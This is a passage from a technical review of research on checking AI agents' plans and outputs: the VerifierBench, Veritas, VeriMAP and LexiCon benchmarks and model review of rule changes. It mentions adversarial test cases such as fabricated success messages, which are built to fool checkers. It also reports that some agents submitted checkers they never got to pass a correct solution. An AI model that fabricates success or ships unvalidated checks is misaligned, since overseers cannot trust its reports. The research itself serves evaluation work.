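| GPT-5, direct | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65% | 99.65% |

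The last three columns leave out plans that received no verdict, mostly because NuSMV could not read their translations. If these plans count as errors, GPT-5's accuracy with translation falls to about 89%.

Both models did better without the formal checker, and GPT-5 took only a third as long. The results imply that GPT-5 passed about 0.5% of the invalid plans when it judged them directly. GPT-4 passed 18.6% of invalid plans in Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld tests, which used different plans.

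Translation produces a formal model that a person can inspect and a proof about that model. The proof applies to the original plan only if the translation is accurate, and Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's translations passed without fully reflecting the plan. VAL could also have checked these plans, since PlanBench problems come with PDDL descriptions. Translation would be more useful for tasks that have no formal description, but the experiment did not include any.

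### Correcting an unrecognised action

*LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for planning under constraints, starts from a PDDL problem and uses templates to turn it into English for the model. This avoids most of the translation problem, because only the model's plan has to be converted back.

If an action in that plan does not follow the required format, the checker replaces it with the closest allowed action by edit distance, the number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. A standard validator then checks the corrected plan.

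This is harmless when a model writes `pickup b` instead of `pick-up b`. But suppose the last action of the tower plan is `stack d b`, and there is no block D. Both `stack a b` and `stack c b` are one letter away. The plan is valid if the program picks the first, but fails if it picks the second, because the arm is holding A. The verdict then depends on how the program breaks a tie, and the model may get credit for a plan that names a nonexistent block. The parser of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues counted such a plan as malformed.

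Forgiving small slips makes sense in a benchmark, which is meant to measure planning, not spelling. In a deployed system, the robot would also have to carry out the corrected action, or the checker would have approved a different plan from the one that runs. A cautious developer could correct an action only when one candidate is clearly closest, and otherwise send it back to the model.

### Programs tested on hidden cases

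A translated plan still needs a checker. When GPT-4-Turbo wrote critics for travel plans, the researchers had told it what to check and had correct code to compare with. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested checkers that models wrote without this help.

The model works as a coding agent and submits one program that returns PASS or FAIL for a solution. It receives the same instruction and environment as an agent that does the task, for example a customer's request with the available tools and database. It is also told what data the program will receive. Before submitting the program, it can explore the environment and test the program on solutions it makes up.

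The researchers then run the program on hidden cases. The benchmark has 222 tasks in three groups: lists of tool calls, changes to the state of an application, and repairs to software. It includes 1,566 valid cases and 3,427 invalid ones. The valid cases include different ways of reaching the right result, and some of the invalid ones are attacks, such as a fabricated success message.

GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the 19 models in the main comparison:

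| Hidden cases | Number | Accepted by GPT-6 Astra's programs |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 222 | 154 (69%) |
| Same solution in a different form | 840 | 573 (68%) |
| Different valid solution | 504 | 285 (57%) |
| *All valid cases* | 1,566 | 1,012 (65%) |
| Ordinary errors | 2,629 | 144 (5%) |
| Attacks | 798 | 84 (11%) |
| *All invalid cases* | 3,427 | 228 (7%) |

The main error is therefore false rejection, and all 19 models showed the same imbalance. The problem was worst for tasks that depend on an application's state, including the customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. Astra's programs accepted an average of 31% of the valid cases there, compared with 93% for lists of tool calls.

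Most programs accepted either all the valid cases or none of them. In a separate set of runs with Astra under four settings, 123 to 135 of the 222 programs accepted every valid case, and 69 to 76 accepted none. Programs that rejected every case, valid or not, accounted for at least 93% of the false rejections. Such programs are easy to detect by testing them on a single solution known to be correct.

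Yin and colleagues traced some of these failures to particular lines of code. In a banking task, the program's list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes, so the program treated the lookup as a forbidden change and rejected all nine valid cases. In a retail task, the program had to recognise an order by its three office items: a keyboard, headphones and an office chair. Its keyword list included "headset" but not "headphones", so it counted only two items and again rejected all nine valid cases.

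The agents could have caught these mistakes with better tests. The researchers examined 16 programs that had imposed a condition the task did not require. For eight of them, the agent had tested only solutions that met the unnecessary condition. For the other eight, the agent never got a correct solution to pass but submitted the program anyway, and said so in its final message. The researchers picked these programs to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each cause is. More reasoning did not help overall, since Astra's score changed by about a point or less when the researchers raised its reasoning effort.

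Checkers written by people also have faults. Before testing any model, the researchers discarded 45 of their original 267 tasks because of errors in the official checkers or answer keys. In 35 cases, the official code counted skipped tests as passes.

### What Veritas adds to a coding agent

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tried to improve model-written checkers by changing the instructions and materials around the model. Veritas adds three things to OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent:

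- *A list of evidence* tells the agent what its program will be able to read. If the database can settle a question, the program must go by the database and ignore what the dialogue suggests. In one banking task, plain OpenCode's program accepted a run with no recorded identity check because the customer had mentioned her date of birth. Veritas's program rejected it.
- *A library* of 19,603 rules and policy titles covers finance, law, banking and airlines. The agent searches it for requirements that the task leaves unstated.
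- *Nine principles* cover how to write the program. One is to use the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong, so that a correct solution in another form can pass.

The researchers compared Veritas with seven plain coding agents, all using the model GLM-5.2. They measured agreement with the benchmarks' official verdicts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A missing verdict counted as an error.

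| Benchmark | OpenCode alone | Best plain agent | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (58 tasks) | 0.563 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified (138 tasks) | 0.678 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench (33 tasks) | 0.336 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| TB-Science (39 tasks) | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.548 |

Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, but its lead over the best plain agent was never more than 0.08. Two runs of the same plain agent, Claude Code, differed by 0.083 on τ²-bench, so any one of these leads could be luck. The gain of 0.224 over OpenCode on τ²-bench is less likely to be luck, but the researchers had used those tasks to design Veritas. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's own coding agent did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where they could compare the two.

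The principles mattered most on τ²-bench. Without them, agreement fell to 0.250, well below plain OpenCode. The agent still had the library and the list of evidence, and it used them to write more conditions, which rejected more correct runs. Removing the library lowered agreement to 0.472. People wrote much of the library, and its airline rules come from other tasks in the same benchmark, so the gain from the library relies on earlier human work.

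Even with the principles, the programs were too strict. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's programs accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, although they rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that the official checkers tended instead to accept wrong solutions. On 33 of 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, for example, the official checker accepted at least one solution with a missing step or a slightly wrong value. VerifierBench also found that generated checkers are too strict, but the two papers share several authors and some of their tasks come from the same benchmarks.

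### One free bag

One of the airline tasks shows where a model-written condition can come from. A customer with silver membership wants the cheapest basic economy round trip from New York to the West Coast, with all the free bags she is entitled to. The airline's policy allows her one free bag. The agent that serves her can read the policy, but the agent that writes the checker is given only the task, the tools and the initial database.

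The researchers had Claude Code write a checker with and without Veritas's three additions. Both programs check the flights, the passenger, the payment and the insurance. They differ in one number, shown here in simplified form:

```
# Claude Code alone
if booking.bags != 0: return FAIL

# Claude Code with Veritas's additions
if booking.bags != 1: return FAIL
```

Claude Code alone searched the database and found that no existing basic-economy booking included a bag. It concluded that the allowance was zero, so its program rejected the correct run, which had one bag. But those records show only what earlier customers booked, and a customer may leave a free bag unused.

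With the additions, the agent found a library rule from another airline task that allows silver members in ordinary economy two free bags. It reasoned that basic economy probably allows one fewer, and that a customer who asks to use her allowance probably has one. Its program accepted the correct run. Both programs rejected the two wrong runs, one that lacked the booking and one that was empty.

The number was right, but it was still a guess. If the airline had given silver members no free bags in basic economy, the same reasoning would have produced a wrong checker. A company that writes a checker for its own agent can avoid the guess by supplying the policy, which was not provided in this test. The example also doesn't show that the additions help Claude Code on average. With them, its overall agreement on τ²-bench fell from 0.726 to 0.688, which is within the normal variation between runs.

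### Checks written together with the plan

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriMAP, a system in which the planner itself writes the checks. The planner divides a task into subtasks and states what the output of each must satisfy. Each check is either a short piece of Python or an English instruction for an LLM judge. If an output fails any check, the system retries the subtask, up to three times by default, and then asks for a new plan. The checks apply to the results of a plan's steps, so they don't test the plan before it starts.

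The planner, GPT-4.1, chose different kinds of check for different tasks. On hard programming tasks from BigCodeBench, the system ran an average of 14 Python checks and two English ones per task. On questions about news articles, it ran about seven English checks and hardly any Python.

In one maths problem, the system had to find a value of $x$ that never solves

$$(1+a)x^4+x^3-(3a+2)x^2-4a=0,$$

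whatever the value of $a$. The weaker model that carried out the subtasks proposed 2 and −2. A Python check put both into the equation. At 2 the left side is always 16, so 2 is a correct answer. At −2 it is always 0, so −2 solves the equation for every $a$. The check caught the mistake, and the model corrected it. A general LLM judge in a comparison system had accepted both values.

Except on the news questions, where nearly all of them were in English, the planner's checks accepted fewer wrong answers than the general judge. On the programming tasks, they also rejected many more correct ones:

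| Tasks | Wrong answers accepted: VeriMAP, general judge | Correct answers rejected: VeriMAP, general judge |
|---|---|---|
| News questions | 21.24%, 18.80% | 4.81%, 14.20% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 2.14%, 13.51% | 18.57%, 0.68% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 22.97%, 71.62% | 21.62%, 0.00% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 6.40%, 12.80% | 0.40%, 1.80% |
| Olympiads (competition maths) | 55.40%, 65.40% | 1.00%, 1.40% |

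These error rates appear to be shares of all tasks, which would make the checks look better than they are. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the system with the general judge got 71.62% of the tasks wrong, and the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers was also 71.62%, so the judge seems to have caught none of them. VeriMAP solved 30 of the 74 tasks. If its error rates refer to the same answers, its checks accepted 17 of the 44 wrong ones and rejected 16 of the 30 correct ones.

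On the competition problems, VeriMAP got 58.8% of the answers wrong, and its checks accepted nearly all of these wrong answers. A planner that can't solve a problem may also be unable to specify the conditions a correct solution must meet. VeriMAP still solved more of these problems than the system with the general judge (41.2% against 29.0%), because catching even a few errors lets it try again.

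### What has to change when the task changes

All of these experiments test newly written checkers. In use, a checker also has to keep up with changes to the robot, the database or the policy. The table compares the work for three invented changes:

| Change | Rule checker | Learned critic |
|---|---|---|
| A household robot gets a `Pour` command | Write its preconditions and effects. Add any fact they need, such as whether a cup is full, and update other actions that affect it. Test one valid plan and one violation of each precondition. | Describe the command in the prompt, or label plans that use it and train again. Then measure the error rates again. |
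| A shop's database changes the order status "shipped" to "dispatched" | Find and change every rule that reads the status, along with the test records. | Possibly nothing for a prompted model, which may understand the new word. A trained critic may need new examples. Either way, measure again. |
| An airline withdraws the free bag for silver members in basic economy | Change one number and every test that expects the old one. | Replace the sentence in the prompt, or correct the labels that the change has made wrong and train again. Then measure again. |

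The effect of a missed update depends on the change. A rule checker that doesn't include `Pour` rejects every plan that contains it, so somebody will soon notice. The change of status is more dangerous. A rule that blocks changes to orders marked "shipped" stops blocking anything once the database uses "dispatched" instead, and no error appears. A rule that allows changes only to orders marked "pending" would be safer, because it would still block changes to dispatched orders. A learned critic returns a verdict in all three cases, whether or not it has been updated for the change.

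Rule checkers have an advantage in testing because a developer can run the old and new versions on the same stored plans and list every verdict that differs. After the change to the baggage rule, only bookings by silver members in basic economy should appear on the list, and any other booking there points to a mistake.

A learned critic allows the same comparison, but a small edit to its prompt or training can change its verdicts on unrelated plans. Even updating the software that runs the model can change them, as it did for one judge in Mohammadi's refund study.

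Measuring the critic's error rates again therefore requires many labelled plans. If the critic passes none of 100 invalid plans, its false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 invalid plans, again with none passed. Measuring false rejections also takes a set of valid plans. Developers can reuse most of a labelled set after a change, but must correct the labels that the change affects.

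Writing a separate program for each task, as in VerifierBench and Veritas, means more programs to update when a policy changes. If the number of free bags changed, every program that checks a basic-economy booking would need updating, while a shared set of policy rules like Soteria's would need only one change. Where a robot can practise safely, a program could also relearn preconditions from recorded attempts, as in the SAGE experiments.

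VerifierBench, Veritas and VeriMAP do not follow any checker through later changes, so they do not report how many hours or how much money upkeep takes. The few hours spent on each rule set for Soteria covered only writing the first version and correcting it.

### Models that draft and review rule changes

The most direct evidence on changing rules comes from *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules. Handschuh et al. based the catalogue on FrameX, a rule engine, and used it to measure several of these combinations.

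In one test, a model had to turn a policy sentence, such as one requiring a receipt for claims above 500 francs, into a formal rule. A program ran each draft on six cases that the model could not see and returned an error message if the draft failed. All five runs ended with a rule that passed every case, three of them at the first attempt. The wording of the error message affected how often the model repaired its rule at the first request. It did so in five of ten runs when the message said only that the program expected a semicolon, and in all ten when the message explained how to separate the parts of the rule.

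A draft can pass all its tests and still be wrong in a case the tests don't cover, so the catalogue also uses a model to review each change before it takes effect. The model reads the stated reason for the change and a list of the decisions the change alters, then reports any that contradict the reason.

Suppose a university lowers its language requirement for applicants whose bachelor's degree was taught in English, while everyone else still needs an advanced English certificate. The list of decisions changed by the new rule includes two applicants without the certificate who were rejected before and are now admitted. One studied in English and was meant to be admitted, but the other studied in German, so the new rule is too broad. The model should report the second case and quote the sentence that this admission contradicts.

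Ordinary code then confirms that the quotation appears in the stated reason and that the case is on the list. A person has to deal with every remark before the system approves the change. The model can therefore delay a change but cannot put one into effect.

In a pilot, gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 20 billion parameters, reviewed 20 changes three times each. Each of ten changes contained one decision that contradicted the stated reason, and the model found it in 29 of 30 reviews. It made no remark in 29 of 30 reviews of the other ten. The changes were short and the contradictions plain, so these results are probably close to the best possible. The method also needs a correct statement of what the change is for and test cases that the faulty rule affects, and the model supplies neither. If no applicant on file had studied in German, the list would have shown no problem.

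Reviewing a whole rule set is harder, and the difficulty grows with the size of the set. Handschuh and colleagues planted one fault each in rule sets, programs and prompts. At 64 rules, models that reviewed the programs and prompts found an unreachable rule, one that can never take effect, in only two or three of ten cases, and they never found a missing rule. Models that reviewed formal rules found the missing rule in three of ten. The models almost always noticed rules that contradicted each other. Ordinary programs that analyse formal rules found every structural fault at every size, without calling a model.

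The size of the task also affects the choice between a rule checker and a prompt. In simulated interviews of up to 48 questions, a model that applied the rules from its prompt was right in at least 58 of 60 runs, about as accurate as the same kind of system with a rule engine. At 64 questions it was right in 39 of 60 runs, and at 96 in 31 of 60, while the system with the engine made no mistakes. When the rules are few and change often, editing a prompt may therefore be cheaper and nearly as accurate. The interviews were synthetic and the researchers used their own engine, so the length at which the prompt becomes less accurate than the engine will differ elsewhere.
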